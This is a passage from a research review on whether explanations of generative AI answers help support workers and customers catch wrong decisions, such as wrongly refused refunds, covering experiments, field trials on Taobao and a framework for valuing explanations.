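Suppose support workers check 100 drafted decisions, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, they accept 60 of the right ones (75%) and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%). With explanations, they accept 76 of the right ones (95%) but reject only 4 of the wrong ones (20%). The number of correct judgments rises from 70 to 80, but the number of wrong decisions that reach customers also rises, from 10 to 16. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss this increase and call the explanations a success.

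The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the assistant is right. Here explanations add 20 points to the acceptance of right answers and 30 points to the acceptance of wrong ones, so

change in accuracy = share right × 20 − share wrong × 30

The explanations improve people's accuracy only if the assistant is right more than 60% of the time. If it were right half the time, they would lower people's accuracy from 62.5% to 57.5%.

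Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these simple rates count agreement as reliance. A worker who already thought the refusal was right would have upheld it without the assistant. In their method, people first decide alone, then see the advice and can change their answer. The researchers look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and check whether people switched when the AI was right and kept their own answer when they were right.

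In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most influential. People with highlights switched to right advice in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for those without, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They rejected wrong advice in 69% of cases, compared with 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people accept right advice without making them noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice.

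This version gives cleaner results, but it differs from the real job, where a support worker with a queue of customers sees the assistant's draft without first writing down a verdict. Most other experiments use the simple rates.

### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Trust is an attitude, and it can change separately from reliance, which is what people do. Asking people whether they trust the assistant or like its explanations is easier than measuring reliance, but it can miss changes in their behavior. In the hotel experiment, people followed right advice more often with highlights, yet their average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlights and 4.45 without them.

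Ratings can also rise when judgments do not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles in three stages. The students were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence did not rise when they saw the answer, but it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after they saw the explanation.

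Satisfaction ratings are no better as a guide for companies, because an explanation can raise them sharply even when the answer is wrong. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to a wrong answer, people's rating of how well the response justified the answer rose from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7, almost exactly as it did for right answers. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%.

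In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that factuality scores mostly raised trust in AI answers that contained errors, a result that is harder to interpret. The scores measure how well text agrees with a source document. The 208 participants, all IBM employees, saw answers first plain and then with each word or phrase marked by its score. In the first of two experiments, about half of an answer on Beyoncé's films was wrong. Trust averaged 2.6 out of 7 for the plain version and between 3.2 and 3.6 for the marked versions. In the second experiment, which used medical and personnel questions, five of the six marking designs also raised trust.

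Higher trust after an answer full of errors may be justified, because the question was about the AI system, and a system that flags its own mistakes may deserve more trust than one that doesn't. The minority who had at first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust once they saw the scores. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores help people adjust their trust in the right direction, but people who give an extreme rating often move towards the middle when asked again. Nobody in the study had to accept or reject an answer, so the ratings do not show whether the scores would have helped the employees catch more errors.

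### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted an assistant's answers. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

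| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of two shares: right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The scores themselves are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the rows can still usefully be compared with each other.

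Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Most of that 10-point drop disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked still usually gave a wrong answer, but they reached the right one 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. Careful people may click more, so the links may explain only part of this difference. The sources in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and audits of AI search engines suggest that a company cannot assume its own will be.

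Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then put the country's population at 213 million, about half the continent's 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Since the contradictions arose by accident, something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because Theta contradicted itself.

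An explanation with a visible flaw can alert people to a wrong answer. If the model wrote more coherently, people would lose this warning, but the model might not make fewer mistakes.

### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems.

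Each person in five groups of 25 judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

The researchers' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Because half of all the answers were wrong, this can be converted into the acceptance of wrong answers:

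wrong answers accepted = false trust × share of all answers accepted / 0.5

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 0.473 × 0.573 / 0.5, or 54%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
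| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Only two-sided explanations clearly made people both more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Palod and colleagues say the same of reasoning traces, but their figures do not support this. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's precision and recall scores imply slightly different rates for wrong answers, 53% with no explanation and 55% with traces, but that gap is also negligible.

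The false trust measure is misleading here. It ranks the group with no explanation worst, although people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. Those people also accepted many more right answers, which lowered the share of their accepted answers that were wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers is a better measure for a company that wants to know how many bad refusals its staff would let through.

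People judged answers equally accurately with traces and with two-sided explanations, so the choice between them depends on which mistake does more harm. People rejected fewer right answers with traces but accepted fewer wrong ones with two-sided explanations. Accepting fewer wrong answers would matter more if each one denied a customer money. Companies that rent their model can usually show only summaries, which improved accuracy less.

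All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between two groups. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations falls within that range.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the traces, which the answering model had produced. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with accepting 36% and judging 67% correctly when they found it unhelpful. Most of the answers that followed unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have served as a warning, much like Theta's contradictions.

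### An experiment in which explanations helped

The most favourable result comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The students, in four groups of 20, chose their own final answers and earned money for each correct one.

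| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both rates by a lot. Students who saw only its answers scored below 60%, which is what they would have scored by copying every answer. Students who also saw its explanations scored above 60%.

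The result in the middle column is harder to achieve than rejecting a wrong answer, because a student who rejects the AI's option can still pick another wrong one. The 47.5% is therefore more impressive than a similar rejection rate on yes-or-no questions. But it comes from only four questions, and a quirk in the model's reasoning on one or two of them could have raised it considerably.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment on visual puzzles, with 20 people per group and an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from about 25% to between 53% and 61%, but no form of explanation improved it significantly further. When the AI was wrong, people who saw written explanations found the right answer in only 16% of cases. This was the lowest rate of any group that saw the AI's answer, although the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

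### What could account for the difference

Whether explanations help may depend on the model's accuracy. If they make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, they help only when the AI is right often enough. A 2025 review of experiments with image heat maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, found that AI accuracy strongly affected the outcomes, while the design of the explanation had surprisingly little influence.

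The AI's accuracy cannot explain why explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not the visual puzzles, because the AI was right on 60% of both. Accuracy also explains little of the gap with Palod and colleagues' results. If 60% of the answers in their study had been right instead of half, and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, one-sided explanations would have raised people's accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 24 on the LSAT.

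Another possibility is that written explanations suit written problems. People have to translate a verbal account of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions to use it, whereas an LSAT explanation uses the same words as the question. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, but they caution that they cannot isolate the cause because their experiments also differed in the models and the quality of the explanations.

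Whether explanations help may depend on whether people can check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. Kim and colleagues' participants could not check a population figure just by thinking about it, and explanations misled them more often unless the figures contradicted each other or they had a link to the facts. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not verify the answers.

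Their results for different levels of knowledge fit this idea only loosely. People who said they might be able to solve a problem given time were right 47% of the time with no explanation, 61% with a one-sided one and 64% with a two-sided one. Those who could not solve it gained less from one-sided explanations, improving from 47% to 51%. But they gained about 12 points from traces, which they should have found hard to check. Some of these groups are small, so the pattern may not be reliable.

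If explanations help by letting people check an answer, they should help more with some refund refusals than with others. A support worker who sees the purchase date and the policy passage next to the draft can check an explanation based on the 30-day limit in seconds. If the refusal depends on whether a torn seam counts as a fault or as wear, the worker may have only a fluent argument to judge by, and the system could write one for either side. Customers can check even less, because they rarely see the records behind the decision.

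Even when people can check an explanation, it may discourage them from trying. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied 200 people who classified prices with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to see it as more responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with abandoning right answers more often. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so the associations with perceived transparency, trust and responsibility are correlations, but they suggest how the same explanation could help some people and mislead others.

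### Pointing out the weak answers

Some explanations directly state where an answer is weak. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers from a RAG system and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. Workers judged each pair first without explanations and then with them.

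The explanations listed the supporting passages, linked each statement to its source or pointed out missing aspects of the topic. For the weaker answers, they included notices, such as one saying that the answer had no traceable origin. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one.

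This is a large effect, but every notice was true by design, so the experiment mostly shows that people pay attention to accurate warnings. Even so, participants did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some chose the other answer because it was clearer or more practical, and several said that sources did not matter for subjective questions. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

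In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to office work. They showed 90 people ten statements about visitors to an online shop. Four of the statements were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them and its output, and a third could see the steps of the analysis in plain language, with errors marked in red. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate).

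| Shown with the statement | Right statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis, with errors marked | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The bottom row is unsurprising, because the software had already found and marked the errors. The result for code is more informative, because people became more confident in the right statements and less confident in the wrong ones even though nothing in the code was marked. About half of them were beginners or had no programming experience. For two of the four wrong statements, the output contained the correct figure, so readers only had to compare two numbers. A support worker could similarly compare an order record with a draft refusal.

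A live system would have to find its weak answers with imperfect methods such as probes or semantic entropy, so its warnings would be less reliable. A worker who gets used to warnings might also take the lack of one as approval. Neither experiment tested imperfect warnings.

### What the wider research adds

Experiments on older kinds of AI have produced equally mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested explanations showing which features influenced a prediction. Two found that these explanations improved reliance, two found that they worsened it, and one found no effect. Because the published results were so inconsistent, Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used a meta-analysis to statistically combine the results of experiments with 4,589 participants.

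The broadest recent survey, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations of AI. Trust was among the outcomes researchers studied most. Only a few experiments tested whether people recognised wrong advice, and only a small share measured how well people did the task.

Reinhard and colleagues cite two studies that are relevant to refunds. In an experiment by Lee and Chew, counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that too much information made people worse at spotting a model's errors, even when they could predict its behaviour. An explanation that scores well on counterfactual simulatability might therefore fail to help a support worker catch a wrongly refused refund.

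Most of the 107 experiments took place online, and only a few used a working AI system. Many relied on written scenarios, mock-ups or a person secretly playing the AI, which lets researchers control when the AI is wrong.

That control makes the experiments less realistic. Kim, Palod, Cohen and their colleagues all used an AI that was wrong 40% to 50% of the time, so that each participant would see enough errors to measure. A company is unlikely to deploy an assistant that is wrong so often. If an assistant is wrong once in 50 cases, a support worker may stop looking for errors, and an experiment with eight or ten questions cannot reproduce that. Support workers also see the same policy and the same style of explanation every day, so they might learn which explanations to doubt, or they might stop reading them.

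## What is known from customer service and other business use?

Few researchers have tested explanations of generative AI on support workers. Only three of the 45 studies in *Explainable Generative AI* concerned finance or business. Philipp Reinhard of the University of Kassel and colleagues have come closest to testing such explanations on support workers.

### From support workshops to a prototype

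*Augmentation through Generative AI* (Reinhard, 2024) reported early findings that AI assistants made stressful customer support conversations less mentally demanding for staff, but that new employees had trouble telling whether the AI's advice was accurate when it came without further context.

More experienced people seem to be better at checking AI answers. *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 IT support workers and managers checked ChatGPT's answers to technical problems without any explanation from the system. They tried the suggested steps, found several errors and noticed that the right steps depended on whether the customer was using a browser or an app. Repetitive phrasing and out-of-place words also made them suspicious.

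In a second workshop, 12 customer service experts saw answers with extra information. They found sources and alternative answers useful, but wanted more help with writing prompts.

The researchers then built a prototype for support workers, using GPT-4 and RAG. They gave it 191 FAQs, help articles and forum posts from a large mobile phone company, and added seven kinds of explanation. Eight experienced users of generative AI thought aloud as they tried it, in sessions that averaged 45 minutes.

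| Explanation | What the prototype displayed | What the testers said |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | References to the retrieved documents | They wanted links they could click, short extracts and a label for internal or external pages |
| Highlights | Phrases coloured by their importance | The colours helped, but "very important" and "mildly important" needed explaining |
| Similar cases | The closest other entries in the database | Cluttered and too long, with misleading titles |
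| Suggested prompts | Three related questions to ask | Too close to the original question |
| Missing information | Details that could change the answer, such as a software version | Repetitive and hard to understand |
| Confidence | A score from 0 to 1 | Always high, which might encourage blind trust |
| Reasoning steps | How the system searched and formed its answer | Well structured but vague |

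No support workers took part in this last test, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The testers imagined they were fixing problems with their own phones, so they acted more like customers than support workers. A support worker who deals with the same fault every week might want even less text or find the similar cases more useful.

The complaint about confidence probably stems from how the prototype calculated the score. It used retrieval similarity, and the test questions came from the researchers' own dataset, so the search probably found a close match nearly every time. Some testers suggested showing confidence only when the system is uncertain. That would save space, but a score based on similarity would still fail to flag many wrong answers.

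The testers' main complaint about the prototype as a whole was too much text. They concentrated on the answer and wanted the explanations hidden behind buttons. Some asked for explanations of the explanations. Two wondered what they could trust, since the model had written some of the explanations. Their worry seems fair, because the researchers checked the quality of the answers with an automated tool but report no test of whether the explanations were faithful.

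### What people liked and what caught errors

The same group had already tested some of these explanations. In *Fact or Fiction?* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2025), 97 people in an online experiment had to spot false statements in a RAG system's answers. They did better with explanations based on sources or on similar cases than with no explanation, but each type took more time and mental effort.

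Sources did well in the experiment, and the testers of the prototype wanted them too. Outside customer service, Kim and colleagues also found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Similar cases are harder to judge. They helped people find errors in the experiment, but one tester of the prototype asked what "similar cases" were, and there was a complaint about having no time to look at them.

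A better layout may reduce some of the effort. The testers asked for collapsible sections and shorter text, which a designer could provide without removing the cases. But some of the effort may be unavoidable, because a similar case helps only if someone reads it and compares it with the answer. People tend to dislike extra reading even when it prevents a mistake, so a company that chose its explanations by asking staff which ones they liked might drop one that works.

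The testers also used shortcuts. One trusted an answer more because it contained the phrase "for some users", and another because it used technical terms, but a wrong answer can contain both. Two testers assumed that an answer was probably right if the alternatives agreed with it, and possibly wrong if they did not. Semantic entropy relies on the same idea, and both fail because wrong answers can also agree. For example, if the retailer has just extended its refund limit to 60 days, three old cases in which it refused a refund after 40 days will make a wrong refusal look right.

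### What large field studies measured

Researchers have studied AI assistants in real support work on a much larger scale, but they compared workers who had the AI with workers who did not, and did not vary the explanations. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) examined technical support for business customers. According to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-based assistant in that study helped workers solve more problems per hour, especially the less skilled ones, while customer satisfaction changed little on average.

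Ni and colleagues ran an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, with support workers who handle refunds, returns and delivery problems. An AI assistant wrote a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, and the worker could send, change or ignore either. Workers with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher ratings, but the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Among the fifth of workers who had the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back.

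A diagnosis can work as a partial explanation. If the assistant mistakes a refund request for a torn coat for a change of mind, a worker who sees that diagnosis can tell why it proposed a refusal and can correct it. But the assistant offered diagnoses and solutions together, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the diagnoses. With or without the assistant, Taobao's workers could also see the customer's order history and search the standard procedures in a panel beside the chat, so they already had most of what they would need to check an ordinary refund decision.

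Explanations could widen the gap between ratings and repeat contacts, since they can raise satisfaction even when the answer is wrong.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes another experiment, which lasted a year and covered 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers who received AI suggestions for their replies responded 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. New workers gained the most. When customers complained repeatedly about the same problem, such as failed deliveries, their mood barely improved because better messages did not fix the problem.

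The experiment also found that after a chatbot had failed to help, a very fast reply from a support worker made some customers suspect they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. A clear notice that a person had taken over might have the same effect without the wait, though this is a guess.

### When support workers supervise an AI agent

In these experiments, the support worker still wrote to the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, also on Taobao, in which an AI agent handled simple chats by itself while a support worker monitored it and took over when necessary. The experiment took place in August 2024 and included 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the AI agent.

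Software monitored the AI agent and alerted the worker when a chat seemed likely to fail. Some alerts flagged problems beyond the AI agent's abilities, and others flagged frustrated customers. Workers who took over after an alert about the AI agent's abilities maintained the quality of service. Those who took over after an alert about frustration were less successful, and they sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Overall, chats of the kind that the AI agent could handle became shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower.

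A short account of what went wrong would plausibly help a worker who joins an angry conversation. For example, the worker might learn that the customer has asked twice about a missing refund and that the AI agent looked up the wrong order. The experiment compared workers with and without the AI agent, so it does not show whether such an account helps. Its findings on timing suggest that the account would have to arrive early. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became too upset, they put in more effort and ratings fell less.

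The experiment also shows why the time and effort that Reinhard and colleagues measured could matter so much. Taobao's support workers earned a base rate for each chat, multiplied by a bonus for quality, and the average chat lasted 462 seconds. If reading sources added 30 seconds to each chat, chats would take 6.5% longer, and workers would earn less per hour unless a higher bonus made up for it. If the extra reading caught one more error in every 50 chats, each additional error caught would require 25 minutes of work. A company might find that worthwhile to prevent a wrongly refused refund, but not to correct a mistake about opening hours.

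### How customers respond to more detail

Most research on customers measures how they feel about an explanation. *Why should I trust you?* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of Service Management*) reports two experiments on how much detail to give. In the first, 249 people visited the website of an invented company that recommended nutrition and wellness plans. Half received a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors behind the recommendation. The others received a 120-word explanation that also covered how the system had calculated the recommendation.

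People who received the longer version felt that they understood the system slightly better, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. They also felt more reassured. The researchers had expected the short version to work better, because too much information might confuse people.

The second experiment used car insurance and a much bigger contrast, 53 words against 398. It also varied whether the explanation appeared automatically or only after a click on a button. The table gives the average ratings that the 235 participants gave their own understanding:

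| How the explanation appeared | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| After a click | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer explanation helped only when it appeared automatically, and even then the difference was less than half a standard deviation. Nizette and colleagues suggest that control over the explanation adds to the information people have to deal with. A simpler reason may be that some people with the button never clicked it, so the explanation's length could not have affected them. The researchers advise companies to offer either more detail or more control, but not both.

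People who felt more reassured tended to see the AI as more competent, and those who saw it as competent were more willing to accept the service. These results do not establish that companies should write long explanations, because both websites only pretended to analyse the visitors' data. The long explanations described a calculation that never took place, yet people still felt that they understood the system better. Nizette and colleagues ask whether explanations might create an illusion of understanding. Nobody had to judge whether a recommendation was good, so the experiments also cannot show whether detail would help a customer reject a bad one.

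A refused refund also differs from a recommendation because the customer has already paid and wants to know what to do next. One sentence stating the deciding fact may be more useful to them than an account of how the system weighed the facts.

### Trials with real customers

No published trial appears to have randomly varied explanations of a generative AI system's answers in live customer service. A few trials have tested the effects of related information, such as why a company uses AI.

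Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues (*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate*, 2023) found in six experiments that customers think companies use bots to cut costs at the customer's expense. This belief makes them less satisfied with service from a bot than from a person. A company might therefore try to explain what the customer gains from the bot.

In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) planned to test this at the University of Cologne. An AI system would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear a standard introduction, and the other half would also hear a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example that it could offer an earlier appointment. The main measure was the share of customers who booked. The trial was due to end in December 2025, but a year later its results do not seem to be public.

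One possible weakness of the design is that, according to the registration, everyone due a call on the same day would be in the same group. Calls were to run from 23 November to 18 December, so the trial would in effect compare at most 26 days instead of 8,000 independent customers. A technical fault or an unusual set of customers on one day could noticeably change the result.

Giving customers extra information can have side effects. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI and employees in tandem* describes a completed field experiment in which employees stepped in when a chatbot could not answer. Customers who knew about the employees wanted to make a good impression and wrote as they would to a person. The chatbot was less able to process this more complex language, so it passed more requests to the employees. A modern language model would probably handle the language better, but a company that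 tests an explanation should still expect it to change what customers write, as well as what they think of the answer.

### What support products display

Companies that sell AI for customer service advertise transparency, but a description of a feature is not evidence that it helps anyone. One of these companies, Unless, is a useful example because it describes separately what customers, staff and auditors receive.

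When customers first make contact, they see a notice that they are talking to an AI. The company that buys the product can change the wording but cannot turn the notice off. Staff can open a past conversation, click on an answer and see its sources. When the AI agent carries out a procedure, the product records who triggered it, what information it used and what happened next. A data protection officer can read these records but cannot change the system's settings, and the company can export the records for a regulator.

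The customer's notice does not explain any particular answer. Unless suggests that staff consult the records when a customer asks why the AI agent said something, so the customer may depend on an employee for an explanation. It also promises that staff can see "exactly which Source was used", but the only sources in its list of logged items are those the system retrieved, which may not be the ones that shaped the answer. Unless publishes no measurements of whether the records help staff find errors or help customers understand a decision.

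The sources an AI cites may come from colleagues. The University of St. Gallen's *How humans and AI work together in service processes* (2026) summarises a study by Reinhard and others, who interviewed 41 employees, managers and AI experts between 2020 and 2024. They found that support staff had begun to routinely document their work and feed these records to the AI. A cited source may therefore be a note that another support worker wrote after one difficult case, which is a good reason to label the different types of source, as the prototype's testers requested.

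### Which explanations each group can use

A customer usually cannot check how the assistant interpreted the policy, but knows when a coat arrived and whether it was torn. The most usable explanation is therefore probably a short statement of the facts and the rule behind the decision, such as "You bought this coat on 3 March and asked for a refund on 12 April. Our limit is 30 days." If the order record has the wrong date, the customer can say so immediately. The statement should appear without a click, and the customer needs a way to reach someone who can correct the record. Nearly 400 words about how the system works might make the customer feel better informed, but would make the wrong date harder to spot.

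The evidence best supports giving support workers a link that opens the source at the relevant passage, with the document's date and author. Such links helped people find errors, and they suit staff who already check facts against records. For decisions without a clear rule, such as whether a torn seam counts as a fault, it is worth including a button that opens similar cases. Each case should show its date and outcome, so that workers can ignore cases that predate a policy change. New staff may need the links and cases more than experienced staff do. A confidence score calculated from the search is not usable for this work, and written reasoning steps would need to be much more specific than those in the prototype.

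Quality supervisors have received the least attention, and no study described here tested explanations on them. A supervisor could not check the sources for every answer, because there are too many chats. Each worker in the Taobao experiment handled more than a thousand in at most a month, or over 30 a day, so a team of 20 would handle more than 600 a day. Totals would be more useful, such as the number of refusals that followed each policy page or procedure. If 25 of yesterday's 90 refusals came after the search fetched last year's policy, the supervisor would know which page to remove and which cases to reopen first. An engineer could then rerun a few of those cases without the old page to find out whether it caused the refusals.

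## How should a company evaluate explanations in live service?

A company will probably have to test for itself whether explanations help its support workers. Only 128 (0.7%) of the 18,254 explainable AI papers covered by the literature search in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) tested explanations on people. A good test costs money, so the company should first estimate the most that an explanation could improve its decisions.

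### The most an explanation could achieve

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it improves a particular decision. To apply this, a company has to list the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is right, and the payoff of each combination of action and facts.

Suppose a support worker accepts or rejects each draft the assistant writes. Accepting a wrong draft costs the company $20, and rejecting a correct one wastes $2 of the worker's time. Of every 1,000 drafts, 40 are wrong. Four of those errors depend on facts that aren't in any record, such as whether the customer has worn the coat.

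| Who decides | Wrong drafts accepted | Right drafts rejected | Cost per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only that 4% of drafts are wrong | 40 | 0 | $800 |
| Support workers without explanations | 20 | 10 | $420 |
| Support workers with explanations | 16 | 10 | $340 |
| An ideal reader of the order record and the policy | 4 | 0 | $80 |

The person in the top row accepts everything, because rejecting all 1,000 drafts would cost $1,920. Guo and colleagues define three values, which here come to:

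- theoretic value: $800 − $80 = $720, the most that anyone could gain from reading the case
- human-complementary value: $420 − $80 = $340, the part of that gain which workers do not already achieve
- behavioural value: $420 − $340 = $80, the measured effect of showing the explanation

Strictly, the human-complementary value compares the ideal reader with someone who makes the best possible use of the workers' verdicts, which in this example means following them.

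The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, so a company can estimate it from past cases before building anything. If most errors depended on facts missing from the records, no explanation of the draft could help much. Estimating the human-complementary value requires a trial in which workers decide without explanations. If they already catch nearly every detectable error, explanations can add little.

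Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did poorly without help, and highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and they had already used almost all the information in the explanations. None of them raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point, which a trial run without explanations could have predicted.

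### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both. Let X be the input, Y the output and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

A reader who has the explanation can always ignore it, so the left side cannot be smaller than the right. A reader without it can compute it from X and Y and then act as the first reader would, so the left side cannot be larger either. The paper's proof instead uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that information produced from other information, without knowledge of the true answer, cannot support better decisions than the original. By the same argument, an ideal reader of the whole input would not need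 the draft.

Unlike the ideal reader, a support worker may not have opened all of the input, which can include several pages of retrieved policy. Workers in the two Alibaba experiments were also handling about three chats at once. And nobody on the staff knows how often the draft is wrong for each combination of facts, as the ideal reader would.

Explanations can therefore help people who lack some of the evidence, or who have it but don't work out what follows from it. A link to the clause about loyalty members would help a worker who hasn't read the policy. A line that sets the purchase date beside the 30-day limit would help someone who has read it but is in a hurry. A new employee with no sense of when drafts go wrong may gain nothing from either, unless the explanation directly states how likely the draft is to be wrong.

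The proof does not cover explanations that show workers something they could not otherwise see, such as a record from another department. In that case, the company should consider giving workers the record itself. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends the idea with a version of SHAP that accounts for what the input reveals about the right decision as well as about the AI's prediction. This version improved people's decisions more than an existing method did, but nobody has yet reported testing it in a working service.

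### What to measure

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong drafts that workers reject or correct / all wrong drafts |
| Right drafts wrongly rejected | Right drafts whose decision workers overturn / all right drafts |
| Handling time | Seconds from the draft's appearance to the worker's reply |
| Repeat contacts | Conversations after which the customer returns with the same problem within seven days / all conversations |
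| Upheld complaints | Complaints decided in the customer's favour per 1,000 conversations |

The top two rows measure appropriate reliance, so a company should treat errors caught as the main outcome and always report correct drafts rejected beside it. Small changes in the rate of these rejections matter because correct drafts are common. If the rate rose from 1% to 2%, workers would reject 96 more correct drafts in every 10,000 conversations.

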